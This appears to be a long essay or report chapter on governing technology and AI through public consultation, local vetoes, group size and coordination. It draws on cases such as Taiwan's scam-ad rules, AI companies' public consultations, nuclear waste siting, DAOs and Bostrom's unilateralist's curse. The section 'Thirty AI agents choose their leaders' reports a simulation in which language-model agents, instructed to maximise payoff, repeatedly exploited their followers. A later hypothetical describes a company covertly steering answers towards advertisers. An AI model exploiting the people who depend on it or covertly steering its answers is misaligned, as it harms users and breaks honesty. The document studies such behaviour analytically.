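The order of events helps narrow down why the advertisements declined. The scanning began in December 2023, before the assembly, but the advertisements peaked in 2024, so scanning alone didn't stop them at first. The duty to verify advertisers began in January 2025. The government first fined Meta, Facebook's owner, NT$1 million on 22 May 2025, then another NT$15 million on 30 June (Taipei Times (2025)). The count had already dropped below 1,000 a week by mid-June, so the fines can't explain most of the fall, although the threat of them may. Platforms were also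 removing advertisements on their own initiative. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reports that Meta took down 10.9 million in Taiwan between March 2024 and July 2026.

The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of identity checks, fast removal and scanning, backed by a state that could punish the platforms. The assembly could affect the advertisements only by influencing the law, and the figures can't show how much it did. Comparing the results with those of a country that passed a similar law without an assembly would help to estimate this.

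Overall fraud has declined less than scam advertisements have. TWSE, Taiwan's stock exchange, cites police figures showing losses of NT$5.991 billion (about US$200 million) in November 2025, down 57% from August 2024. Those losses include scams that did not involve advertisements, and fraudsters who could no longer advertise may have turned to other methods.

### AI companies that asked the public

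Since 2023, AI companies have run or joined several consultations on how their models should behave, but none was binding on the companies.

| Project | Participants | Method | Change that the organisers name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023) | About 1,000 Americans | Voting on one another's principles in Polis | One principle in the rules for Claude 3 |
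| Democratic Inputs to AI (OpenAI, 2023–24) | Different groups for each of ten outside teams | Ten methods, each with a $100,000 grant | A new team at OpenAI, but no change to a model |
| Collective alignment (OpenAI, 2025) | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Ranking possible answers to contested questions | Some edits to OpenAI's written rules |
| Global Dialogues (Collective Intelligence Project, 2025) | More than 10,000 people in over 70 countries | Six rounds of online deliberation | None |
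| Industry-Wide Forum (Stanford, November 2025) | 503 people in the United States and India | Deliberative polling | None |

Anthropic's project is the easiest to trace from start to finish. The company turned the public's most widely supported statements into a *constitution*, a list of written principles used to train a model. This constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, and the company trained a small research model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes and did about as well at language and mathematics. Anthropic didn't sell that model, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, about respecting the rights of people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

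OpenAI said at the outset that its first experiments would not be binding. Its 2025 exercise had more direct results. The company compared participants' rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, it adopted some changes, put off others and rejected some, including a proposal to allow political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI may have been right to reject that proposal, because there are good reasons to worry about mass-produced political persuasion. But the participants had no way to appeal, and OpenAI decided what their answers meant and which to act on.

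The organisers of Global Dialogues and the Stanford forum name no such changes. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its work in 2025, says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the project's Global Dialogues. It also says that the project's evaluations, which turn public priorities into tests for AI models, influenced how companies tuned their models and planned releases, but it doesn't identify a model that behaves differently as a result. The claim could still be true, because companies keep much of this work secret, but the project lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft Research among its partners and would benefit from being seen as influential.

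Some of the evaluations may matter more than the opinion surveys. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, the project and local groups asked chatbots practical questions about voting. Most of the models gave generic and irrelevant answers, often even when the question supplied the local context. A developer can fix that fault, and anyone can repeat the test to check the fix. It is harder to know what a company should do with the survey finding that 58% of participants thought AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives.

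Stanford's *People Shaping AI* describes the November 2025 forum, whose corporate partners included Cohere, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The participants discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. They were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks. They were wary of medical and financial tasks, but more open to them if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess.

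Those are usable design rules. A company could have announced that its agents would now ask before making a payment, but the statements that accompanied the results contained no commitment that specific. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the findings underscored the importance of Cohere's existing priorities. Stanford planned a second forum in 2026 with more companies.

### The European citizens' panel

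Governments have made similarly loose promises. The Brussels Times reports that the European Commission said its work would be informed by 23 recommendations on "democratic resilience" from a panel of about 150 randomly chosen people. The panel, drawn from all 27 EU countries, met for three sessions over three months. AI was one of many topics, alongside media literacy, inequality and preparing for crises. According to the newspaper, the recommendations include more reliable information and safer online spaces.

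A promise like that is hard to check. The Commission could make it easier by publishing which recommendations it accepts, what it will do about each one and by when. Its announcement thanked the participants and said that the proposals build on the European Democracy Shield, an initiative it presented in November 2025.

### Towns that could refuse nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and several countries want to bury it deep underground. Finland, Sweden and the United States gave people living near proposed sites very different amounts of power over the choice of site.

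Finland's nuclear law of 1987 lets the host municipality veto a nuclear waste repository, and the national government can't override it. Posiva, the company responsible for the waste, studied four sites in detail and judged the rock suitable at all of them. It applied to build at Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki, which already had nuclear reactors. The council agreed in January 2000 by 20 votes to 7, and the national parliament approved the project the following year by 159 to 3. Posiva received its construction licence in 2015 and began trial runs, without spent fuel, in 2024.

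In Sweden, residents of two municipalities in the thinly populated north voted against further studies for a nuclear waste site, Storuman in 1995 and Malå in 1997, and the Swedish waste company, SKB, left. SKB then compared Oskarshamn and Östhammar, two municipalities that already had nuclear plants and were willing to continue. It chose a site in Östhammar in 2009, and the council consented in 2020. Sweden's municipal veto is weaker than Finland's because the government can in principle override it for a nuclear waste site of national importance if there is no better place, although it never had to do so.

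The United States also began by comparing several sites, but in 1987 Congress ordered the government to study only Yucca Mountain, in Nevada. The state's governor objected in 2002, as the law allowed, and Congress overrode him. Nevada kept fighting the project in the courts and Congress, and funding ran out about a decade later, after the government had spent roughly $15 billion. The government still has no permanent repository for this waste, and it pays power companies damages for failing to take the fuel.

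Finland and Sweden, where local communities could refuse a repository for spent nuclear fuel, both have sites, while the United States, which overrode Nevada's objections, has none. Three cases are too few to show that the veto made the difference. Eurajoki and Östhammar had hosted reactors for decades and depended on them for jobs and taxes, whereas Nevada has no nuclear power plants and its residents remembered the fallout from weapons tests. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, which takes waste from weapons production, strengthens the argument for local consent because it opened in 1999 with strong support from the nearby town of Carlsbad.

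The comparison also depends on whose consent counts. Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, broadly favoured the project, but the state of Nevada opposed it. If only the nearest community had needed to agree, Yucca Mountain would have looked like a success for local consent. Finland has no equivalent of an American state that could have blocked Eurajoki's decision.

SKB agreed to spend 1.5 to 2 billion kronor on development in the two Swedish municipalities shortlisted for its nuclear waste repository. Critics of such deals say that poor towns will accept risks that rich ones refuse. But three-quarters of the money was for the municipality that didn't get the repository, so neither had to accept the waste to benefit.

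Because SKB knew that a town could veto the project, it had to answer local questions for years before it asked for a decision, and it left when a town said no. A town can use its planning powers in a similar way against a data centre, but not to keep out an AI model that its residents reach over the internet.

### Engineered mice on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard

Local people can also influence a technology while scientists are still designing it. Lyme disease is common on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two islands off Massachusetts. Ticks pick up the bacterium that causes it largely from white-footed mice. In 2016 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked the islanders whether they wanted his team to develop mice that are immune to the disease and pass the immunity on to their young. Releasing enough of these mice might break the cycle of infection.

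He asked before his team had made any such mice, and promised to stop if the communities didn't want them. Committees of residents on each island guided the project, which also held public meetings. Many islanders were interested but set conditions. They preferred mice that contain only mouse DNA, and they didn't want a *gene drive*, a mechanism that passes a trait to nearly all offspring and so spreads it through a wild population. The team designed the mice accordingly.

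Both conditions made the work harder. Without a gene drive, for example, the researchers would have to release very large numbers of mice for the immunity to become established. By mid-2025 they were still working in the laboratory and had released no engineered mice on either island. Any release would also need approval from state and federal regulators. The project shows that residents can change the design of a technology, but it has not yet shown that the result is safe or effective.

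Islands are unusually well suited to this approach, because the people who agree to the mice are the people who will live with them, and the sea keeps most of the mice from spreading. It is hard to get agreement from everyone affected by a widely used AI model. Esvelt also had no investors waiting for a product, so he was free to drop the project if the islanders said no.

### Is consultation without power just publicity?

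In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation as rungs on a ladder. She placed consultation in the middle, under the heading of "tokenism", because those consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. Her criticism also applies to the AI forums. A company that takes part in one can show that it listened to a representative public and then adopt only the suggestions that require no sacrifice. Outsiders may never learn which ones it ignored.

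Kris Rose, who worked on public forums at Meta, supports consultation but recalls in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that companies and governments treated many of the early efforts as "nice to have" and kept them apart from the main decisions. He thinks this could change now that public anger about AI has become a commercial and political risk. A company worried about a backlash has more reason to listen, but also more reason to want good publicity.

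Rose argues that regular consultation rebuilds trust, and cites Tang's figures for Taiwan, where trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Tang describes this as trust in the presidency, and Taiwan had a different president by 2020. It was also having unusual success against Covid at the time, so most of the rise may have been unrelated to digital consultations.

Arnstein's objection doesn't apply equally to all advice. Taiwan's assembly had no power, but the ministry that ran it also wrote and enforced rules for platforms, and it wanted to act. Advice can help a willing decision-maker choose among measures or resist lobbyists. It is weaker when it is unwelcome, a point Tang makes more bluntly: "listening without power changes nothing." None of the AI consultations described here made a company give up a product or a substantial amount of revenue, so they provide little evidence of what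 would happen if a company didn't like the advice.

Making the advice binding would create other problems. Voters can't remove a randomly chosen panel. If Taiwan's assembly had written the law itself, the shortage of members who didn't use computers at work would have mattered much more. Giving a group power may also worsen its reasoning if organisers haven't prepared the members well, as the study by Niemeyer and colleagues suggested.

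*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving a panel power without letting it write laws. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after three months of training. It would choose three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by companies, research organisations and members of the public who collect 100,000 signatures. Any company that wanted to sell a model to the federal government would have to train it on one of the three.

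Companies could still sell other models to everyone else. Frazier doubts that many would give up federal contracts, and he expects large firms and charities to prefer models that meet the same standard. The proposal relies on the government's power as a customer. A council that buys home care could similarly insist on a right of appeal. The proposal also avoids imposing one set of values, since it would offer three constitutions to choose from.

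The council would have less control than this suggests. It could choose constitutions but not draft them, although later councils could amend the ones already chosen. If companies wrote eight of the ten submissions and the council picked three of those eight, the companies that wrote the winners would not have to change anything. The council would also rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. The office would probably help prepare the training material, and it would screen the submissions, check how the resulting models behave and advise on when to revise the rules. An administration that controlled the office could therefore influence the council's decisions without overruling them.

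Frazier says the details need more work, and some of these faults are fixable. For instance, Congress could reserve a share of the shortlist for submissions from outside the industry, or give the council its own staff. Enforcement would be harder to fix. If a company refused all three constitutions, an agency that already relied on its model would have to stop buying it, and would be tempted to ask for an exemption.

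## How large can a governing body grow before it stops answering to its members?

Members who depend on a governing body can't credibly threaten to leave it, just as an agency that relies on a company's model can't credibly threaten to stop buying it. Size may make this worse, since a leader with thousands of members will hardly notice when one leaves.

*Size and Democracy* (1973), by the political scientists Robert Dahl and Edward Tufte, describes a tension in how large a political unit should be. Citizens of a small unit find it easier to understand the issues, take part and influence the result, but a large unit can deal with more of the problems that affect them. For example, a town of 2,000 people could decide in an evening where to put a bus stop, but it could hardly inspect an AI company.

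Larger size can also help citizens control their leaders. Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and Serritzlew list arguments on both sides in *The organization of the local welfare state*. Small units supposedly make politicians more responsive, while large ones have more competitive politics, more parties and interest groups, and more serious media coverage.

### A leader who can afford to lose a member

Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, a preprint, use a mathematical model to work out where the limit on size might lie. In the model, people can join a group to share a fixed cost, but they hand over control to its leader. For example, several home-care providers might share an expert who checks AI tools, and let one of the providers decide how the expert spends the time. The model uses these symbols:

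- m is the number of members, including the leader.
- κ is the cost of running the group for one round. Members share it equally, so each pays κ/m.
- ℓ is what a member loses each round by giving up control. The leader doesn't bear this loss.
- d is what the leader gains each round by exploiting one member, and what that member loses.
- α is the probability that an exploited member notices and leaves at the next opportunity.
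- δ is the probability that the arrangement continues after each round.
- L is the number of rounds for which members are locked in before they can leave.

Joining is worthwhile if the saving, κ − κ/m, is at least as large as ℓ. This gives the smallest useful group:

m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ)

Suppose κ is 10 and ℓ is 6. The formula gives 2.5, so a group needs at least three members. In a group of two, the follower would bear 5 and lose another 6 in control, for a total of 11, which is more than the 10 it would bear alone. In a group of three, the total is 9.33. If ℓ were 10 or more, no group would be large enough to be worth joining.

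The leader's incentives set the upper limit on the group's size. When one member leaves a group of m, the leader's share of the total cost κ rises by κ/(m(m − 1)), so the leader of a larger group has less reason to keep each member. With κ = 10, the increase is 1.67 in a group of three, 0.08 in a group of 12 and 0.01 in a group of 30.

Now suppose that d is 0.5, α is 0.8, δ is 0.9 and L is 1. A leader who exploits one member gains 0.5 at once. There is an 80% chance that the member then leaves, and the leader can expect to pay the higher share for another nine rounds on average. In a group of 12 the expected loss is 0.55, so exploitation doesn't pay. In a group of 13 it is only 0.46, so exploitation does pay. The general condition for an accountable group, meaning one whose leader gains nothing by exploiting a member, is:

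m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / (d(1 − δ^L))

With these numbers the right-hand side is 144, which allows 12 members (12 × 11 = 132) but not 13 (13 × 12 = 156). Groups of 3 to 12 are therefore both worth joining and accountable, and 30 people would need at least three leaders. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change | Largest accountable group | Fewest leaders for 30 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 | 3 |
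| Exploited members are half as likely to leave (α = 0.4) | 9 | 4 |
| Members are locked in for five rounds (L = 5) | 5 | 6 |
| The shared cost is four times as high (κ = 40) | 24 | 2 |

A long lock-in is especially harmful because the leader can exploit a member for all five rounds, and the arrangement may end before the member can leave. A higher shared cost helps because it makes each member's contribution worth more to the leader, but quadrupling the cost only doubles the size limit.

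These limits show which groups could be accountable, but don't predict that people will form them. A larger group may keep its members despite exploiting them. In the example, an exploited member of a group of 12 bears a total cost of 7.33 per round, compared with 10 for acting alone, so she has a good reason to leave only if another group will take her. The model treats α as fixed, but α would probably fall if there were no rival groups. If so, having several leaders to choose from helps make each of them accountable.

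The model also leaves out audits, legal penalties, reputation and collective exit, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues mention as other ways of controlling a leader. Any of these could keep the leader of a larger group accountable. If everyone walked out on a leader of 30 people, the leader would lose 10 per round instead of 0.33. Even a 1% chance of that would outweigh a gain of 0.5. Audits don't depend on anyone leaving, and in Olken's Javanese villages they worked, while inviting residents to meetings had little effect on average. The limit of 12 therefore applies only to what members can achieve by leaving one at a time.

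Experiments with people suggest that monitoring makes larger groups workable. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chávez and others of Chilean fishers who share fishing grounds. When monitoring was cheap, the fishers often formed a single group of everybody. Without monitoring, they formed many more, much smaller groups.

### Thirty AI agents choose their leaders

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also ran ten simulations of the model, each with 30 agents controlled by GPT-6 Luna, a small language model. The agents could lead a group, join one or stay independent, and could change this choice every five rounds. Half of the simulations began with one leader over everybody and half with everybody independent. In theory, the settings made groups of three to seven both worth joining and accountable. Exploited agents always left at the next opportunity.

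The groups never stabilised. Agents joined larger groups to reduce their costs, leaders exploited them, and the exploited agents left to join or found other groups. Some groups reached 14 members. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues count a period as polycentric if at least two groups of accountable size exist, which was true in 117 of 200 periods. This test is easy to meet, since agents spent only 25–30% of their time in such groups.

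Leaders took 92% of the benefit of sharing costs when the agents had begun independently, and 104% when the agents had begun under one leader. In the second case, the followers were collectively worse off than if they had all stayed independent. Followers were exploited 53% of the time after a centralised start and 42% of the time after an independent one, but five pairs of simulations are too few to be sure of that difference.

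In the simulations, leaders exploited followers even in groups that count as accountable under the formula. The formula assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves, but the simulated leaders could attract new followers and sometimes win back old ones. Similarly, if an unhappy resident leaves a care home with a waiting list, the home can fill the room within days.

The larger model, GPT-6 Sol, seemed to rely on this more than Luna did. Given the same 1,988 decisions, Sol began new exploitation in 42% of cases and Luna in 32%. In the cases where only Sol did so, its explanations mostly mentioned replacing members, while Luna's mentioned the higher costs that would follow. However, a model's explanation may not be the real reason for its choice, and Sol never played a full game of its own.

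Every agent had instructions to maximise its own payoff, so the simulations can't show how often AI systems would exploit people without that instruction. Agents also couldn't see whether a leader had exploited anyone else, whereas people who leave a bad group often warn others, which would make replacements harder to find. The simulations are therefore more useful for finding a weak assumption in the formula than for predicting how human groups behave.

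### What happened when Denmark merged its municipalities?

Evidence about people comes mainly from local government, where residents can vote but can't leave without moving house. In 2007 Denmark reduced its 271 municipalities to 98 by merging 239 into 66 and leaving 32 unchanged. The central government imposed the reform, so researchers can compare how the merged and unmerged municipalities changed. It did not choose the merged municipalities at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

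*Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy* (Lassen and Serritzlew, 2011) compared surveys from before and after the reform and found that larger municipalities reduced people's confidence in their ability to take part in politics, an effect it describes as sizeable. Other studies of the reform found lower turnout, less trust that politicians would respond and less satisfaction with local democracy. But Blom-Hansen and colleagues report that such effects are usually limited, particularly in the long term.

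None of these measures directly shows whether councillors in the larger municipalities paid less attention to residents. People can lose confidence in a council that serves them as well as before, or be content with one that neglects them. But turnout measures behaviour rather than just feelings, and lower turnout gives councillors less reason to worry about voters.

The mergers saved little money. Five years later, administrative costs had fallen by 10%, but administration made up only about a tenth of local spending, so the saving was around 1% of the total. Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and colleagues (2016), in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Government Policy Expenditure*, found no net saving once they included other services. Roads became cheaper, for instance, but employment programmes became more expensive. Spending per user on schools, childcare and care for the elderly didn't depend on municipality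 size. School grades rose after the reform, but by almost the same amount in merged and unmerged municipalities.

This is probably because merging two municipalities doesn't merge their schools or nursing homes. Most of the work goes on in the same buildings with the same number of pupils or residents, so any savings from scale would have to come from larger schools and homes.

The same may be true of AI. Training a model has a very large fixed cost, which more users can share. A board that hears complaints about a home-care assistant makes no comparable saving by serving more clients, because twice as many clients will make roughly twice as many complaints. Several providers could therefore share a model and keep separate boards.

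The Danish studies compared the cost and quality of services, such as schools, that both large and small municipalities could already run. They did not test whether a small municipality could take on a job such as checking the safety of a new model, so they don't show that small units can do everything large ones can.

### Do larger populations have less control over their leaders?

Gerring and Veenendaal (2020), in *Representativeness*, a chapter of their book *Population and Politics*, examine the same question across many countries and regions. They find that people in larger communities have fewer direct connections with their representatives and trust politicians less. In another chapter, *Participation*, they find that larger communities also have lower turnout and that people there feel less able to influence politics.

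Other chapters of the book give reasons to prefer large communities. *Contestation* finds that elections tend to be more competitive in larger ones. In a small town, people may know the mayor personally, but nobody may be willing to run against him. *Concentration* finds that larger populations tend to have power spread over more institutions, such as regional governments and second chambers of parliament. According to Carsten Anckar's review of the book, further chapters find that leaders of larger states spend less time in office and that vote-buying is less common in larger communities.

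James Madison, who helped draft the US constitution, made an older argument for size. He feared that in a small community the same majority would outvote the same minority on every issue. In a large and varied one, people who lose on one question may be in the majority on the next. The delegation model can't represent the danger of a permanent majority, because its members never vote.

Most of the book's comparisons are correlations. Larger communities tend to be more diverse, and the effects of population are hard to separate from those of land area, which the book leaves out. Anckar also complains that too many of its comparisons within countries come from the United States. On the broadest question, Gerring and Veenendaal find no clear relationship between a country's population and how democratic it is.

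This evidence suggests that growth weakens members' control through personal contact and participation, but makes organised opposition more likely. A large body can still answer to its members if they can vote for a rival leader, but customers of an AI company have no such vote. Nested levels of the kind Ostrom described might keep some advantages of both small and large bodies. Røiseland and Vabo doubt that a trade-off based on elected councils still holds when people also take part in government through networks.

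### Organisations where people can buy votes

Some organisations have tried to do without a leader. A *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, keeps its rules in software on a blockchain, a shared record that no single operator controls. Members hold voting tokens and can propose changes, and the software can carry out the ones that pass. DAOs run lending services, fund scientific research and manage virtual worlds.

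Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), in *Slaying the Dragon*, warn that a few people may hold most of the tokens, that few members vote and that control may become centralised in practice. The most common rule gives each token one vote, so anyone can buy more influence.

Low turnout makes unequal ownership matter more. Suppose a DAO has 1,000 members and 100,000 tokens. Ten founders own 30,000 of them, and the other 990 members share the rest. If all the founders vote but the holders of only a tenth of the other tokens do, the founders cast 30,000 of 37,000 votes, or 81%. They control every decision with less than a third of the tokens. Quadratic voting would reduce their advantage only if the DAO could stop them from splitting their tokens among several accounts.

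Members can leave by selling their tokens, which puts some pressure on the founders because heavy selling lowers the value of the founders' own tokens. But the seller's votes pass to the buyer, so if the founders are buying, each departure gives them more control. In the delegation model, the leader always loses something when a member leaves.

A DAO can run on decentralised technology and still have centralised authority. Thousands of computers may keep copies of the record while ten people decide what the organisation does. Many DAOs vote on a central website because blockchain fees are high, and Balietti and colleagues note that a DAO might then fail to honour the result.

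### Can users of AI services really leave?

None of these studies followed the customers of an AI company, so they can only help us reason about whether exit would work there. The delegation model would have to change to fit such a company, because a leader who shares a fixed cost loses less from each departure as the group grows, while a company that sells subscriptions loses the customer's whole payment however many customers it has.

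Suppose a company earns £20 a month from each subscriber, and could earn £3 more from each by secretly steering its model's answers towards advertisers' products. Its revenue would rise if fewer than 13% of subscribers left as a result, whether it had a thousand or a hundred million. If 20% noticed and 30% of those left, the company would lose only 6% of its subscribers. Customers' ability to notice and to go elsewhere may therefore matter more than the company's size.

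A pattern of odd recommendations is hard for users to notice because they see only their own conversations. A single one looks like an ordinary mistake, and it may take thousands of answers to reveal the pattern. Independent testing would help.

Some customers can switch suppliers more easily than others. Somebody who uses a chatbot for recipes can try another one the same day. A home-care provider may have years of notes in one supplier's format, staff who know only that system and a year left on its contract. This is the kind of lock-in that cut the largest accountable group from 12 to 5. Customers also have few companies to choose from, and switching may not fix the problem if rival models share the same faults, as Spiro found for three older ones. Anyone with suitable hardware can make a more complete exit by running an open-weight model.

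Even when leaving is easy, it gives power only to customers, not to the other people a model affects. A company may also lose customers for being cautious, for example if its model refuses requests that a rival's would accept. And a company that is gaining customers quickly can replace those who leave in protest, as the leaders in the simulations did.

Large buyers have more influence, because a company will notice when a national health service cancels its contract. Smaller buyers could gain some of that influence by acting together. Fifty home-care providers, for example, might form a buying group that negotiates one contract and can move them all to another supplier at once. They would need a way to stop the group's managers from favouring a supplier for their own benefit, and a provider that left would lose the group's discount.

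## What do decentralised actors fail to coordinate?

Fifty home-care providers could form a buying group because all of them want the discount, and a provider that stays out mostly hurts itself. Joint action is harder when one actor's mistake, haste or neglect harms everyone else. This can happen in four main ways, and not all of them require a central authority. Sometimes a simple voting rule is enough, and having many independent actors helps with some problems.

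### One approval or two?

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares ways of organising people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough. The table assumes that reviewers judge independently and each approve 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones.

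| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 30% |
| Two reviewers must both agree | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two reviewers is enough | 96% | 51% |
| Two out of three must agree | 90% | 22% |

When both must agree, a bad project gets through 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). When either can approve it alone, it gets through 51% of the time, because both reject it only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7).

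Moving from the strict two-person rule to the loose one lets in another 32% of the good projects and another 42% of the bad ones. If good and bad projects are equally common, the loose rule is better only when a bad project does less than about three-quarters as much harm as a good one does good. If nine projects in ten are good, the loose rule is better until a bad one does nearly seven times as much harm as a good one does good. Book publishing suits the loose rule, because a second publisher may take a good novel that the first turned down, and a bad novel does little damage. For a technology that could kill many people, the strict rule is better even when 99 releases in 100 are good, if a bad release does more than about 75 times as much harm as a good one does good.

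There are also rules in between. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, given that each extra review uses resources. In the table, requiring two of three reviewers to agree does better than a single reviewer on both measures, but it takes three reviews instead of one.

Decentralised governance can let any one body approve a technology, or let any one body block it. If six companies can each release a dangerous model, it gets released as soon as one of them decides to. If six national regulators must each license a model before anyone can sell it, one refusal keeps it off the market. Both arrangements spread authority over six bodies, but the first risks releasing harmful models, while the second risks blocking useful ones.

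### The most optimistic actor decides

When one approval is enough, adding actors adds danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed this for actors who all want the common good. If each has a probability p of misjudging a harmful act as a good one, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N actors goes ahead is:

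1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 5%, the chance that at least one actor acts is 5% for one actor, 23% for five, 64% for twenty and over 99% for a hundred. No actor in this example is selfish or biased towards acting. Condorcet's juries improve with size because the majority decides, but here the actor with the highest estimate decides, and that estimate tends to be further from the truth in a larger group.

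One actor's decision can affect many others, as happened with rabbits in Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced them, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 for hunting. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a similar case in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead, and the temperature drops for all of them.

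Giving every country a veto creates the opposite problem. If any of twenty countries can block a useful treaty, and each is 5% likely to misjudge it as harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 64%. An intermediate threshold works much better. If an act needs the support of any three of the twenty, the chance that a harmful one goes ahead falls from 64% to about 8%, and a useful one will almost certainly get three supporters. Countries can adopt this rule without a central authority by agreeing that none will act without the support of two others.

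Such an agreement is possible only if the actors know about one another. If they don't, each can still require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model used by Bostrom and colleagues, two actors should each go ahead only if the estimated benefit is at least about half the size of a typical error in the estimate. With four actors, the threshold rises to the full size of a typical error.

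Scientists have jointly restrained their research without a central order. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. But the moratorium lasted well under a year, and observing it did not mean losing billions of dollars in sales to a competitor.

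The main objection is that people who act alone have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might not have improved history overall, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites that admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that some recklessness helped.

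The objection is convincing for acts that can do only limited damage, but less so for publishing instructions for making a deadly virus, where one mistake could outweigh many successes. The 64% figure also assumes that the actors' errors are independent. If all twenty rely on the same safety test, the chance that at least one of them makes a mistake falls towards 5%. Shared information can therefore make this kind of accident less likely, even though it makes a jury less reliable.

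### When restraint costs the one who shows it

In a race, everybody may understand the danger and go ahead anyway. The figures below are one company's payoffs, in arbitrary units, when it and a rival must each decide whether to test a new model for six months or rush it out. The rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company tests | 10 | 2 |
| Company rushes | 12 | 5 |

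Each company does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 5, when both could have got 10 by testing. Sharing evidence about the danger doesn't help, because neither company has misjudged anything. A fine of 4 for rushing would help, since it would cut the payoffs in the bottom row to 8 and 1, but somebody has to detect the rushed release and collect the fine. Companies that expect to compete for years might instead punish a rush by rushing next time, though this threat is weak if the winner of the first race gains a lasting lead.

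Before the first nuclear test, American scientists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what they would have done if the calculation had shown a 1% risk of ending life on Earth, and if ruling it out would have taken another ten years. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany was building a bomb and wouldn't stop for a 1% risk.

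### The weakest link, the total and the best shot

Some goals depend on the least careful participant, and others on the most successful one. The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew this distinction in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), and Scott Barrett applied similar ideas to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). The AI examples and calculations in this section are illustrations.

| What the result depends on | Global example | AI example | With ten separate actors |
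| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weakest contributor | Eradicating smallpox | Stopping thieves from copying a model that ten companies hold | If each is 95% likely to succeed, all ten succeed 60% of the time |
| The total | Cutting greenhouse gases | Reducing the number of AI-written scams | If one of ten equal contributors drops out, a tenth of the effort goes |
| The best single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Finding a reliable way to test whether a model is safe | If each is 20% likely to succeed, at least one succeeds 89% of the time |

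Smallpox could return from any country where the virus survived, so eradication had to wait for Somalia, where the last natural case occurred in 1977. Goals like this don't always require force, because richer countries can pay for vaccination in poorer ones to protect themselves. When the result depends instead on everyone's combined effort, each contributor is tempted to leave the work to others, as the villagers in Olken's study did with road inspections.

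Decentralisation has a clear advantage when only one actor needs to succeed, provided that actor shares the result. The same problem can later require success everywhere, as when a vaccine that one group invented is used to eradicate a disease.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom combines several of these problems into an argument that decentralised control of technology may eventually be fatal. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The argument has five steps:

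1. If technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that could devastate civilisation. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.
2. The world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition". States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are involved. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
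3. In that condition, the new capabilities would make devastation extremely likely.
4. Milder remedies would give only partial protection.
5. General protection therefore requires extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

The first three steps make up the hypothesis, and the last two are about policy. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim to know that it is true.

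To support the third step, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 in a world of eight billion, would use such a weapon and could not be deterred. The danger can also come from ordinary motives. Two governments might each fear that the other will strike first, or billions of people might each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster.

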